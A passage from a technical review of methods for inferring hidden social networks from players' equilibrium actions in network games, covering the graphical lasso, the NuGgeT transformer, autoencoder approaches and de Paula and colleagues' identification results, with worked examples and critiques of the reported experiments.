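The other is a form of the graphical lasso, which estimates the inverse of the covariance matrix. In Gaussian data, an entry of this inverse is zero when two variables are independent once all the others are known. Dong, Wai and colleagues (2026), in *From topology learning to graph generation*, a review of methods for inferring networks, give the standard version. It maximises

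ln det Θ − tr(SΘ) − ρ‖Θ‖₁,

where S is the covariance matrix of the data, Θ is the estimate of its inverse, and ρ‖Θ‖₁ is an ℓ1 penalty of strength ρ. This objective does include a log-determinant.

But the inverse covariance differs from the interaction matrix. When private benefits are independent and have equal variance, the inverse covariance is proportional to (I − βG)², and squaring adds entries for players who share a neighbour. In the line of three, players 1 and 3 have no link, but their entry is 0.25 when σ is 1.

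Leng and colleagues use the version that Lake and Tenenbaum (2010) developed in *Discovering Structure by Learning Sparse Graphs* to model how people organise concepts. In one example, Lake and Tenenbaum infer a network of 50 mammals from 85 properties such as "lives in water". They assume that a property varies smoothly over the network and set Θ equal to the graph Laplacian with the same positive constant added to every diagonal entry. Links can't be negative, so the model represents only positive correlations. This restriction happens to help in the line of three with a positive β, because the misleading entry of 0.25 has the sign of a negative link.

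With strategic substitutes, both baselines give wrong results. If β changes sign in the line of three, neighbours' actions have a correlation of −0.87, while those of players 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.71. Correlation therefore ranks the false link between players 1 and 3 first. Lake and Tenenbaum's model does too, and would return only that link if it had unlimited data and no sparsity penalty. Leng and colleagues' first algorithm recovers the line when given the correct negative β.

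### Results on simulated games

Leng and colleagues tested the algorithms on games with 20 players and 50 rounds. They drew networks from three standard families of random graphs and chose a positive β for each network so that the spectral radius of βG ranged between 0 and 1. Private benefits were either independent or homophilous, with some added noise. The algorithms received the true β.

The paper reports AUCs for 20 networks in each setting. The independent version generally ranked links better than correlation or Lake and Tenenbaum's method when private benefits were independent, as it assumes. The homophily version generally did so when private benefits were homophilous, as it assumes. The simulations included only strategic complements, because the baselines don't apply to substitutes.

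All the methods generally improved as the spectral radius rose, since stronger influence is easier to detect in the actions. But the graphical lasso became less accurate as the spectral radius neared 1. Leng and colleagues suggest that the covariance matrix is hard to invert reliably near that value because its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest.

Their further tests, at a spectral radius of 0.6, varied one condition at a time:

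- Denser networks were harder to recover in all three families, perhaps because the influences of several neighbours blend together.
- More rounds generally helped, but least in networks where every pair had the same chance of a link.
- In the homophily version, noise in the private benefits did little harm until its standard deviation exceeded 1.

The supplement also reports better results with stronger homophily. However, it labels the smoothest patterns of private benefits as weak homophily, which is backwards, so it is unclear which patterns gave the better results.

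The algorithms also estimated private benefits well. The table gives R², the share of variance in the true private benefits that the estimates explain, averaged over 30 repetitions at a spectral radius of 0.6.

| Network family | Typical number of links | R², independent benefits | R², homophilous benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair linked with probability 0.2 | 38 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| Small world: local links, some rewired at random | 40 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
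| New players link to one existing player, preferring popular ones | 19 | 0.937 | 0.909 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a player's action already reflects that player's private benefit. Before any rewiring, the small-world network has 20 players in a circle, each linked to the nearest two on either side. At the same spectral radius, with independent private benefits, using the actions as the estimates would give an R² of about 0.83. The algorithm's 0.955 is a real improvement, but a high R² doesn't show that the inferred network is right.

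The AUCs are also higher than an analyst with an unknown network could expect. For their own algorithm and the graphical lasso, Leng and colleagues used the penalties that gave the best average performance over the 20 networks, which requires knowing those networks. The comparison between the two methods is still reasonable, since both had this advantage.

Rossi and colleagues wrote their own implementation of both algorithms, since no public code was available, and tuned the penalties on separate networks. They tested strategic substitutes as well as complements. With strong homophily, they report that both algorithms, like the simpler baselines, performed well for only one of these two types of interaction. One reason may be that homophily makes neighbours' actions similar, which works against the differences that substitution creates. The sign of β could be another reason, because the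 paper describes how they tuned the penalties but not how they set β.

### Guarantees and later methods

Leng and colleagues don't prove that either algorithm recovers the true network, and they name this as a topic for future work. Dong and colleagues' review, published six years later, still uses their method as its example for linear-quadratic games and mentions no such proof. The review also describes the method as learning β, but both algorithms take β as an input.

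Existing guarantees cover other situations. Barik and Honorio prove a bound on the number of rounds, but only for games without private benefits. Xin and colleagues prove that a convex method eventually finds the exact links in a linear-quadratic game, even with one-way influence and some noise. But their method needs a record of players adjusting from one period to the next while the analyst deliberately disturbs some of them.

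Other recent work deals with the choice of penalties and prior knowledge about the network. Dong and colleagues describe unrolling, which turns the steps of an optimisation algorithm into the layers of a neural network. In one such method, a neural network sets the graphical lasso's sparsity penalty, so the analyst doesn't have to tune it by hand. The methods they describe assume smooth data or the graphical lasso's model, not a game, and without adaptation would have the same difficulty with substitutes.

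*Learning Graph Topology with Functional Priors via Bilevel Optimization* (2026) includes the game in its prior assumptions about the network. An inner problem computes the equilibrium for each candidate network, and an outer problem favours networks with a high total payoff to players at that equilibrium. This could help choose between networks that fit the data equally well, but only if the real network formed in a way that raised total payoffs. The analyst must also know the payoff function, including how much players gain or lose from what others do, which can't be inferred from equilibrium actions.

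## Can the network be predicted without stating a utility function?

Leng and colleagues' method requires an analyst to assume linear-quadratic payoffs and supply a β with the right sign. Rossi and colleagues' neural network requires neither, but it must be trained on games that have known links and share the unknown utility function.

### Three games with a common form

Rossi and colleagues start from three games with continuous actions and mutual links. In each one, they write the equilibrium actions as

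a = F(G) H(b),

where F depends only on the network and H only on the players' own characteristics. They set the strength of a link between players i and j to 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i is player i's number of links. The largest eigenvalue of G is then 1, so the linear-quadratic game is stable whenever β is between −1 and 1.

| Game | Payoff of player i | F(G) | H(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | b_i a_i − a_i²/2 + β a_i Σ_j G_ij a_j | (I − βG)⁻¹ | b |
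| Linear influence, continuous version | a_i(Σ_j G_ij a_j − b_i) | G⁻¹ | b |
| Barik and Honorio's game | Minus the distance between a_i and Σ_j G_ij a_j | Leading eigenvector of G | 1 |

In the linear influence game, player i's payoff is linear in their own action, with slope Σ_j G_ij a_j − b_i, where b_i is the player's threshold. Since actions can now be any number, a player with a nonzero slope can always gain by changing their action, so an equilibrium requires every slope to be zero. This gives Ga = b, but it also makes every player indifferent, because every action then gives a payoff of zero. Players therefore have no incentive to choose their equilibrium actions, which serve only to keep their neighbours indifferent.

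Many networks have no such equilibrium. In the line of three, players 1 and 3 respond only to player 2, so both can be indifferent only if their thresholds are equal. When G has no inverse, Rossi and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, the nearest substitute. In the line of three, this gives the actions that would be an equilibrium if players 1 and 3 both had the average of their two thresholds. The same thing happens in any network where two players have the same single neighbour, which is common in the tree-shaped networks they simulate. Such data test whether a method can invert a formula, but they provide little evidence about strategic behaviour.

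In Barik and Honorio's game, with these link strengths, the leading eigenvector gives each player an action proportional to the square root of their number of links. Four players in a line would choose (1, 1.41, 1.41, 1), which shows how many links each player has but not which end player is attached to which middle player. The rounds differ only in the noise that Rossi and colleagues add to each player's action. They also require the noisy actions to stay close to equilibrium. Neighbours' errors would then have to be similar, so the noise itself could be informative.

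### When do neighbours act alike?

Each eigenvector of G is a pattern of actions, and its eigenvalue λ measures how closely neighbours' actions match in that pattern. Neighbours act alike when λ is 1, act in opposite ways when λ is −1, and have nearly unrelated actions when λ is near 0. With homophily of strength α, the variance of each pattern is 1/((1 − βλ)²(1 − αλ)) in the linear-quadratic game and 1/(λ²(1 − αλ)) in the continuous linear influence game. The table applies these formulas to three cases.

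| Pattern | Linear-quadratic, β = 0.8, α = 0.8 | Linear-quadratic, β = −0.8, α = 0 | Linear influence, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours alike (λ = 1) | 125 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Little relation (λ = 0.1) | 1.3 | 0.86 | 109 |
| Neighbours opposite (λ = −1) | 0.17 | 25 | 0.56 |

With complements and strong homophily, the pattern in which neighbours agree has about 730 times the variance of the opposite pattern, so similar actions are a useful sign of a link. With substitutes and no homophily, dissimilar actions are the useful sign. In the linear influence game, the patterns with the largest variance are those in which neighbours neither agree nor disagree, so neither similarity nor dissimilarity helps much. An analyst who doesn't know the game can't tell which rule to apply, but a program trained on enough examples might learn the right one.

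### How the model turns actions into links

Rossi and colleagues call their model NuGgeT, for Network Game Transformer. A transformer is a neural network that compares the items in its input, here the players, and forms weighted averages of them, a procedure called attention.

NuGgeT expands each action a into ten numbers of the form max(0, wa + c), and learns w and c during training. One number might equal the action when it is positive and zero otherwise, while another might equal the action's absolute value when it is negative and zero otherwise. This expansion lets the model respond to more than the product of two actions.

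It then compares every pair of players by multiplying their expanded actions in each round, using learned weights, and adding the results over all rounds. With suitable weights, this total is the sum of a_i a_j, which is proportional to the covariance if actions average zero. Other weights give other measures of similarity.

For example, in the three rounds where the players in the line take turns having a private benefit of 1, plain products give player 1 totals of 3.5 with itself, 4 with player 2 and 2.5 with player 3. The softmax function raises e to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1. The weights here are 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, so player 2 counts most in player 1's average.

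In every round, the model uses these weights to average the players' expanded actions. It computes ten averages for each player, each from a different set of learned comparisons. A small neural network then combines these averages with the player's own expanded action into a list of numbers for that player in that round.

The decoder, the last part of the model, scores one pair of players at a time. It multiplies the two players' lists entry by entry and adds the products over all rounds. Another small neural network turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

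Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with score s, the loss is −ln s if the players have a link and −ln(1 − s) if they don't. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if there is a link and 2.3 if there isn't. If 30% of the training pairs with a certain pattern of actions have a link, the score with the lowest average loss for those pairs is 0.3. A well-trained model's score therefore estimates the probability of a link, but only for games and networks like those in the training set.

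The common form a = F(G)H(b) motivates this design, but NuGgeT doesn't use this form in its calculation. It also doesn't check whether its predicted network could have produced the actions as an equilibrium.

### The order of players and rounds

The numbering of players is arbitrary, so swapping the labels of players 5 and 12 should swap them in the predicted links and change nothing else. The order of rounds shouldn't matter either when the rounds of one example don't correspond to those of another. NuGgeT meets both conditions because it uses the same weights for every player and every round and combines the results only by adding. Twenty players can be numbered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so a model that didn't meet the first condition would have to learn from a few hundred examples that the numbering is irrelevant.

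*Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models* (Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues, 2016) introduces DeepGraph, which also learns from example networks. It treats the covariance matrix like an image and applies filters that combine entries a fixed distance apart. Nearby pixels in a photograph often belong to the same object, but two rows of a covariance matrix are close together only because of how someone numbered the players, so renumbering them can change DeepGraph's predictions. DeepGraph also needs more layers for larger groups, whereas NuGgeT has the same number of weights for any group size, so an analyst can train it on small groups and apply it to larger ones.

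NuGgeT ignores the order of rounds, which loses information when the rounds correspond across networks. Every village in the Indian survey answered the same questions, and answers about beds might reveal more about links than answers about electricity, but NuGgeT can't use that difference directly. Its decoder also gives the same score to the link from i to j as to the link from j to i, so an analyst interested in one-way influence would need to replace the decoder.

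### Results on simulated games

Rossi and colleagues simulated networks of 20 players from the three families that Leng and colleagues had used. They used 850 networks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. They compared their method with correlation, its negative, the graphical lasso and DeepGraph. They also compared it with the methods designed for each game, which were Leng and colleagues' two algorithms for the linear-quadratic game and Barik and Honorio's regression for their own game.

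In these 2022 tests, NuGgeT matched or beat every other method on linear-quadratic games, with DeepGraph second. Its lead was largest when homophily was strongest. In that case, both learned models did well with substitutes and complements, because they had learned from examples how linked players behave. NuGgeT also had the best results on the other two games. It needed fewer training networks than DeepGraph to perform similarly, and its results generally declined less as the number of players grew.

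All the methods did much worse on linear influence games when the network was random or small-world, two of the three families tested. These networks often have an eigenvalue very close to zero. Since the variance formula divides by λ², an eigenvalue of 0.05 multiplies a pattern's variance by 400. One pattern then dominates, and the actions in different rounds are nearly multiples of each other, so extra rounds add little information. The third family consists of trees, in which each new player links to one existing player. Many trees have eigenvalues of exactly zero, but the pseudoinverse discards the corresponding patterns. The methods therefore did best on trees, even though the game usually has no exact equilibrium on them.

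NuGgeT had an advantage over methods that don't learn from examples. It was trained on 850 networks containing 161,500 labelled pairs of players, while the game-specific methods used known networks only to choose their penalties. The examples also contain information about what kind of network is likely. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on only one family of networks will probably predict networks from that family. A method such as Leng and colleagues' doesn't do this automatically.

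Knowing that the network is a tree greatly narrows the possibilities. Specifying an arbitrary network of 20 players takes 190 bits, one for each pair. There are 20¹⁸ possible trees, so an analyst who knows the network is a tree needs only about 78 bits to specify it, even before seeing any actions. In the family where each pair has a link with probability 0.2, a method can learn little about the network from the examples except its density, which leaves about 137 bits. On Barik and Honorio's game, NuGgeT's lead was largest on trees, as one would expect if much of the lead came from recognising the family. The experiments don't include a comparison method that knows the network is a tree, so they can't show how much of the lead came from the actions.

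### The noise test

Since real players may be near an equilibrium rather than exactly at one, Rossi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the actions on tree-shaped networks. They report accuracy, the percentage of pairs the model classifies correctly.

| Standard deviation of noise | Reported accuracy | Wrong pairs per network, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.87% | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 99.33% | 1.3 |
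| 0.20 | 95.50% | 8.6 |

A tree of 20 players has 19 links, so a program that always answers "no link" would be 90% accurate. The fall to 95.50% therefore removes almost half of the model's advantage over that program.

However, the noise may be very strong. Rossi and colleagues scaled the actions to unit norm. If this means the squares of the 20 actions in a round add up to 1, a typical action is about 0.22, and noise of 0.20 is nearly as large. In that case, it would be a good result to make fewer than half as many errors as an empty network.

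A bigger problem is that the paper reports the same numbers for all three games, down to the standard errors. Results from games with such different equilibria would almost never agree to two decimal places at every noise level, so two of the columns are probably copies of the third. The figures are unlikely to come from Barik and Honorio's game, because every player with one link takes the same action at its exact equilibrium, and no method could match these players to the right neighbours with 99.87% accuracy. The test therefore gives some evidence that NuGgeT tolerates noise in one unidentified game, but no evidence about the other two.

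### What takes the place of the utility function?

NuGgeT uses its training set in place of a utility function. The training set shows how actions relate to links in this game and supplies a prior, which is a set of expectations about the network before the actions are observed. Barik and Honorio's method for payoffs of unknown form needs a record of payoffs instead of known networks.

Rossi and colleagues envisage a government agency that asks a small population to name their friends, trains the model on their answers and choices, and then predicts a larger population's network from choices alone. This would save a lot of surveying, but it assumes that both populations play the same game, which an analyst who doesn't know the utility function can't check directly. A model trained on villages where neighbours copy each other would give misleading scores in a village where neighbours share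 equipment and so have less reason to buy their own.

The two populations also need similar networks. Rossi and colleagues trained and tested on the same family of networks each time, and leave transfer between families to future work. They also say their method can't guarantee a unique network. For example, if half of the training examples were five-player rings and half were the matching five-pointed stars, even a perfect model would give all ten pairs a score of 0.5. If all the training examples were rings, the model would confidently predict a ring even when the true network was a star.

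Even accurate predictions may not be evidence of influence. Suppose β is zero, so nobody responds to anyone else, but linked players have similar private benefits. Each player's action then equals their private benefit, and the covariance between players' actions depends on the links only through homophily. A model trained on such data could predict friendships very well, but if a planner used the predicted network to spread a new practice, encouraging one person would have no effect on the others.

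### Learning without example networks

Other models learn a network by being trained to reproduce the data. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) does this for moving objects, such as particles connected by invisible springs. Its model is a variational autoencoder. The encoder uses the observed paths to give each pair of objects a probability of being linked, and the decoder uses the links to predict how the objects will move. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises link probabilities that differ from a prior, which can be uniform or favour few links.

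Kipf and colleagues found that a decoder can predict well without using the links, because over a short time most objects keep moving at about the same speed. They therefore train it to predict ten steps ahead, by which time the effects of the links have built up. They report that in simulated physical systems the model accurately recovered the true links. Rossi and colleagues object that this kind of training doesn't validate the learned links. That objection is stronger for the data on basketball players, where there are no true links to compare with. A more basic difference is that equilibrium data show only where the players ended up in each round, so the model has no next step to predict.

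*Learning Latent Structures in Network Games via Data-Dependent Gated-Prior Graph Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the autoencoder to equilibrium actions. Its model, GPGVAE, needs no example networks from the game of interest. The decoder is trained to reproduce the actions from the network and a list of 256 numbers for each player that represent everything else about that player.

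In an early experiment in the paper, this reproduction by itself predicted links no better than guessing. With a uniform prior on links, the AUC was about 0.5 on linear-quadratic games with 20 players and 100 rounds. This is probably because the 256 numbers can serve as unrestricted private benefits, which let almost any network fit the data.

Yu and colleagues solve this by building the prior from the data. If actions are complements, the prior probability of a link is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two players' actions. For substitutes it is (1 − ρ)/2. In the line of three players with β = 0.5, the prior probability is 0.94 for the true links and 0.86 for the false link between players 1 and 3. The autoencoder can then adjust these probabilities, but much of the information about the links comes from the correlations.

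A separate neural network chooses between the two priors using the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. When complements and homophily are strong, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. Yu and colleagues trained this network beforehand on 2,000 simulated networks, each with one of the three games that Rossi and colleagues analysed. When they instead trained the whole model at once, it often chose the wrong prior. GPGVAE does not require a stated utility function for the game at hand, but it learned to choose the prior from games with known utility functions.

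This choice also doesn't show whether actions are complements or substitutes, although the paper describes it that way. In the simulated examples, the label is whichever prior ranks the true links better. The label usually matches the sign of β, but homophily can make them differ. For two linked players with β = −0.2 and α = 0.8, Rossi and colleagues' covariance formula gives a correlation of 0.60, so the correct label would be "complements" even though their actions are substitutes. When GPGVAE outputs "complements" on real data, the result shows only that linked players probably act alike.

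In simulations of linear-quadratic games, Yu and colleagues report that their method had higher AUCs than every other method they tested, with the clearest gains for strong substitutes. The gains were negligible on Barik and Honorio's game. On trees, for example, the AUC was 0.680, against 0.676 for the next best method, and the standard deviation across networks was about 0.05. They didn't test NuGgeT, so these results don't show what an analyst loses by having no example networks.

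### Other sources of prior knowledge

A prior can also come from a theory of how networks form. In *Network Games Induced Prior for Graph Topology Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest that social networks organise themselves to produce high total activity in a linear-quadratic game with complements. Their method therefore favours networks with more total activity at equilibrium. The analyst must state a utility function for this prior, but the fit to the data assumes only that neighbours have similar values.

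The evidence for this theory is thin. Zhang and colleagues rewired links at random in three real networks and found that activity fell more in a karate club and a network of Wikipedia votes than in a network of dolphins. They also show that a simplified version of their prior favours hubs, because a link to a player with a high private benefit raises anyone's activity the most. Their main simulation used 50 players and only ten rounds, and its networks also had hubs because they grew around popular players. With so little data, a prior that favours hubs should help on these networks, but it could cause errors on networks without hubs.

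*Learning Graph Topology with Functional Priors via Bilevel Optimization* extends the idea to a second kind of game, in which players compete in a race or tournament and their actions have upper and lower limits.

An analyst often knows a few of the links but has no complete network to train on. In 2025, *Guided Structural Inference* proposed an autoencoder that can use partial knowledge such as known links, limits on the number of links per node and an overall preference for sparse networks. The paper addresses hidden networks in general, not games, but the same kind of information could rule out some of the networks that fit a set of equilibrium actions.

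### Using the context of each round

In *Strategic Prediction with Latent Aggregative Games* (2019) and *Predicting deliberative outcomes* (2020), Garg and Jaakkola use a description of what the players are deciding. For a United Nations vote, this might be the text of the resolution. Their method needs no example networks, but it assumes a form for the payoffs.

Each player chooses a mixed strategy σ_i, which is a list of probabilities for the possible actions, such as yes, no and abstain. The payoff is

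σ_i · (Σ_j G_ij σ_j − z_i) + τ × (entropy of σ_i).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The list z_i works like a set of thresholds, one for each action, and the model calculates it from the description of the round. Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads probability across the actions, so a positive τ rewards some randomness.

For each vote, the model uses z_i to give every player a starting strategy. The players then adjust their strategies several times (five in the main experiments) in response to the weighted total of the others' strategies. Training adjusts the influences G_ij and the rule for calculating z_i so that the final probabilities better match the actual votes. An ℓ1 penalty keeps the number of influences small.

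Garg and Jaakkola prove that a simplified version can recover the links themselves, including whether each influence is positive or negative. The likelihood methods for yes-or-no games can't guarantee this, because many networks have the same pure-strategy equilibria. The extra information comes from the starting strategies. Because the description changes from vote to vote, some players start out more inclined to vote yes than before, and the analyst can see whose votes change along with theirs.

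The theorem covers yes-or-no choices with a single round of adjustment, and it treats the starting strategies as known. In the experiments, the model estimated these strategies and allowed five rounds of adjustment, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply there. The theorem also requires a very large number of votes. Even if all the unknown constants in its condition equalled 1, it would require more than 6,400 d² ln N votes for N players with up to d influences each, or about 127,000 for nine players with up to three influences each.

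Garg and Jaakkola tested the method on cases that the nine justices of the US Supreme Court decided between 1994 and 2005. Each case had 32 yes-or-no attributes, such as what the lower court had done. They counted an influence as correct if it ran between two justices in the same group (conservative, liberal or moderate), or from a conservative or liberal to a moderate. All 18 of the strongest positive influences met this standard, compared with 16 of 22 and 11 of 16 for their two earlier methods. An influence picked at random would meet it 47% of the time, since 34 of the 72 possible influences do.

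The result is well above chance, but the standard used to judge it assumes that moderates never influence the other justices, and nobody measured who persuaded whom. As with the senators, similar views can also look like influence, and the estimates would include any shared outlook among the justices that the 32 attributes don't capture.

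## What do observed differences in incentives add?

Garg and Jaakkola's models learn from a description of what the players are deciding in each round. Economists use a related idea for continuous actions. If an analyst can measure something that shifts one player's private benefit and varies from round to round, they can infer the links from how its effect spreads to other players.

In the earlier two-player example, the actions have the same covariance under mutual influence, one-way influence and no influence, but the three explanations differ in how much player 2's action rises when player 1's private benefit does. Suppose player 1 receives a subsidy in some rounds, and each unit adds 1 to player 1's private benefit. A regression of player 2's action on the subsidy then estimates this rise, so the data can distinguish the three explanations. This works however the unobserved parts of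 the two players' private benefits are correlated with each other, as long as they are unrelated to the subsidy.

If each player has their own subsidy, regressing every action on all the subsidies estimates (I − βG)⁻¹, and inverting that matrix recovers the whole network, as in the earlier example of three players in a line. But this calculation assumes that a subsidy directly affects only the player who receives it. The same assumption may fail for an incentive such as parents' education, since a student might benefit from a friend's well-educated parents even if the friend's effort stays the same.

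### The model

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski asked whether observed behaviour can reveal whom people respond to, when researchers don't know their reference groups. He concluded that researchers need to specify those groups before they can analyse social effects. De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2025), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, give conditions under which the groups can instead be inferred. In this reference's notation, their model is

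a = βGa + θx + δGx + e.

The vector x lists one measured characteristic of each player, such as a subsidy or local income. Each unit of a player's own characteristic shifts that player's incentive by θ, and each unit of the neighbours' characteristics, weighted by the links, shifts it by δ. The private benefit of the linear-quadratic game is therefore θx + δGx + e, where e is the unobserved part. De Paula and colleagues write y for a, ρ for β, W for G, β for θ, γ for δ and ε for e, so their β is not the peer-effect strength.

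Solving for the actions gives a = Πx plus an error, where

Π = (I − βG)⁻¹(θI + δG).

The entry Π_ij is the total rise in player i's action when x_j rises by 1, after everyone has adjusted. With enough rounds, a regression of each action on everyone's characteristics estimates Π. The characteristics must be unrelated to e. This condition would fail if, for example, a company offered subsidies only to households that were already keen to participate. Otherwise, the analyst needs instrumental variables, which shift x but are unrelated to e. The characteristics must also vary separately across players. If a price were always the same for everyone, the analyst could estimate only the sum of each row of Π from it.

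Π supplies N² equations. The unknowns are the N(N − 1) links and the three numbers β, θ and δ. The difference is N − 3, so there are more equations than unknowns only with at least four players, not two as De Paula and colleagues say. Fixing the scale of G removes one more unknown. Counting can't establish whether Π determines the unknowns, because the equations are nonlinear and may have several solutions or repeat the same information.

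### An example with three players

De Paula and colleagues illustrate the calculation with

Π = (1/455) × [275 310 0; 310 275 0; 0 0 182],

where semicolons separate the rows. Player 3's characteristic affects nobody else, and nobody else's affects player 3, so player 3 has no links. Players 1 and 2 affect each other equally. If the links into player 1 add up to 1, G_12 and G_21 must both be 1.

Player 3 responds only to their own characteristic, so θ = 182/455 = 0.4. To find the other two numbers, multiply the formula for Π by I − βG, which gives

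(I − βG)Π = θI + δG.

The top left entry of this equation is 275/455 − β × 310/455 = 0.4, so β = 93/310 = 0.3. The entry to its right is 310/455 − 0.3 × 275/455 = δ, so δ = 0.5.

Player 3 has no links but is needed to detect the peer effect. Without player 3, the data on players 1 and 2 would fit equally well with θ = 0.60, δ = 0.68 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that neither player responds to the other's action. Players 1 and 2 respond more strongly to their own characteristics (0.60) than player 3 does (0.40), and this difference is evidence of a peer effect because it comes from feedback through the other player.

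This reasoning depends on θ being the same for everyone. If θ could differ between players, a model without peer effects could fit any Π, because the analyst could set each θ_i to Π_ii and treat the other entries as direct effects of neighbours' characteristics. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, gives two ways to let θ differ. The analyst can measure several characteristics, at least one of which has the same direct effect on everyone, or assume that δ is zero, in which case the diagonal of Π⁻¹ gives 1/θ_i for each player.

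### The five assumptions

De Paula and colleagues' result relies on five assumptions about the model. The published version also lists a sixth, that the network stays the same in every round.

| Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|
| No player influences themselves: G_ii = 0 | Otherwise self-influence would be confused with θ |
| Influence dies out: for each player, the sum of \|βG_ij\| is below 1, and \|β\| is below 1 | Otherwise the effect of a change in x might never settle |
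| βθ + δ is not zero | Otherwise the two kinds of network effect cancel out |
| The links into one chosen player add up to 1 | Otherwise doubling G and halving β and δ would change nothing |
| The diagonal entries of G² are not all equal | Otherwise β may be impossible to separate from θ, δ and the links |

The third assumption is easiest to understand from the series

Π = θI + (βθ + δ)(G + βG² + β²G³ + ⋯).

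If θ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and δ = −0.2, a rise in a neighbour's x raises a player's action through the neighbour's action and directly lowers it by the same amount. Π is then 0.4 times the identity matrix and does not depend on the network.

The fifth assumption concerns how much of each player's influence returns to them in two steps. If every link has strength 1, the i-th diagonal entry of G² is the number of player i's mutual links. The assumption holds for the line of three, where the entries are 1, 2 and 1. It fails if everyone has equal links to everyone else. Manski had shown that β and δ can't be separated in that case even when the network is known. The assumption also fails for every network without mutual links, because all the diagonal entries are zero.

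That last case is a substantial restriction. Suppose player 1 influences player 2, who influences player 3, with links of strength 1, β = 0.3, θ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5. Π is the same if β is 0, δ is 0.62 and player 1 also has a direct link of strength 0.3 to player 3. An analyst therefore can't tell whether player 3 responds to player 2's action or directly to player 1's characteristic. In this example, requiring the links into each influenced player to add up to 1 would rule out the second explanation, because its links into player 3 add up to 1.3.

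### Two networks with no link in common

The 2020 version gives a counterexample that uses the five-player ring and star from the section on identification. The two explanations are:

| | β | θ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Star | 1.5 | 1 | −2.5 |

Both networks give the same Π. When a player's own characteristic rises by 1, that player's action rises by 1.32, the actions of the two adjacent players rise by 0.63 each, and the actions of the two opposite players rise by 0.21 each. Both networks violate the fifth assumption because every diagonal entry of G² is 0.5. The star also violates the second assumption because its β is above 1.

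The second assumption is enough by itself to exclude the star, though the algebra showing this is not in the paper. The star can produce the same equilibrium actions as the ring only if its β equals 2 minus the ring's β, so if the ring's β is below 1, the star's is above 1.

The first four assumptions don't rule out mixtures of the two networks. For example, one mixture gives each player links of 0.375 to the adjacent players and 0.125 to the opposite players. With β = 0, θ = 1.32 and δ = 1.68, it satisfies all four assumptions and has the same Π as the ring. Yet players in this mixture respond only to one another's characteristics, while players in the ring respond to one another's actions. The fifth assumption rules out such cases.

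### How many networks can fit?

De Paula and colleagues first prove local identification, which means that no other set of parameters close to the true one gives the same Π. Suppose a small change in G, β, θ and δ left Π the same. The change in G would then have to be a combination of I, G and G². Since G has zeros on its diagonal, the change must too, so the diagonal contributions of I and G² must cancel for every player. If two players have different diagonal entries in G², this is possible only if the coefficients on I and G² are both zero. The change in G must then be a multiple of G, which the fixed scale rules out.

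Even with local identification, a very different network could also fit. De Paula and colleagues prove that the number of solutions with βθ + δ above zero is finite and is the same for every Π that such parameters can produce. They show that a simple case, with a single mutual link and δ = 0, has exactly one solution, so every case does. The same holds when βθ + δ is below zero. An analyst who doesn't know the sign therefore has at most two candidates.

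Sometimes the second candidate is just the first with the signs of β, δ and every link reversed. This makes no practical difference, because each influence βG_ij stays the same. But a second candidate need not take this form, so de Paula and colleagues give two sets of conditions that leave only one:

- β is positive and no link is negative. The off-diagonal entries of Π then have the same sign as βθ + δ.
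- No link is negative, and every player can influence every other, directly or through others. In addition, G has at least two real eigenvalues or β is between −0.71 and 0.71.

The second set allows strategic substitutes. A non-negative network of this kind has only one eigenvector whose entries are all positive. When G has at least two real eigenvalues, that eigenvector corresponds to the largest real eigenvalue of Π if βθ + δ is positive, and to the smallest if βθ + δ is negative. Symmetric networks meet the eigenvalue condition because all their eigenvalues are real.

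Chountas (2025), in *Identification and Estimation in Linear Network Models with Unobserved Network Ties*, objects that analysts often can't know the sign of βθ + δ and that the eigenvalue conditions are hard to interpret. Chountas instead uses the fact that GΠ = ΠG, which holds because Π is a sum of powers of G. If all zero-diagonal matrices that satisfy this equation are multiples of one another, the equation determines G up to a scalar multiple, and the sign is not needed. In the three-player example, every such matrix is a multiple of the correct network.

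This condition is easy to use because the equation is linear in G, and Chountas derives an explicit formula for the estimator. It should also help when the utility function is unknown, because the argument holds for any response that is a weighted sum of powers of G. However, the condition excludes more networks than the fifth assumption does. Chountas notes that it generally fails for bipartite networks, in which the players form two groups and all links run between the groups. For example, if four players are linked in a line, G³ also has a zero diagonal and satisfies the equation, but it includes a false link between the two ends.

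### Shocks that affect everyone

The analyst can remove fixed differences between players, such as one household always using more electricity, by subtracting each player's average over all rounds. A shock that affects everyone in a particular round, such as a recession, is harder to handle if it is correlated with x.

De Paula and colleagues deal with this by requiring every player's incoming links to add up to 1. A common shock then changes all actions by the same amount, so subtracting the average action in each round removes it. They state that Π can still be recovered after this subtraction if no link is negative and every player can influence every other. Chountas says their proof contains a technical error.

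An example shows that the result itself is not true in general. Suppose β is zero. Replace half of each player's link weight with equal links to everyone else, double δ, and raise θ by δ/(N − 1), using the original δ. Every player's action then changes by the same amount, δ/(N − 1) times the sum of all the characteristics. Subtracting the average removes this change, so the original network and the new one, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, fit the data equally well, although a sparsity penalty would favour the original. Chountas's alternative condition essentially requires a group of players with no links to the rest.

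### Estimating the network

An ordinary regression for Π needs more rounds than players. To work with fewer rounds, de Paula and colleagues estimate G directly with a penalty. For any candidate G, β, θ and δ, they calculate the unobserved part e = a − βGa − θx − δGx. At the true values, each player's e is uncorrelated with every player's x, which gives N² moment conditions. They look for values that bring the sample versions of all these conditions close to zero.

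It works in three steps:

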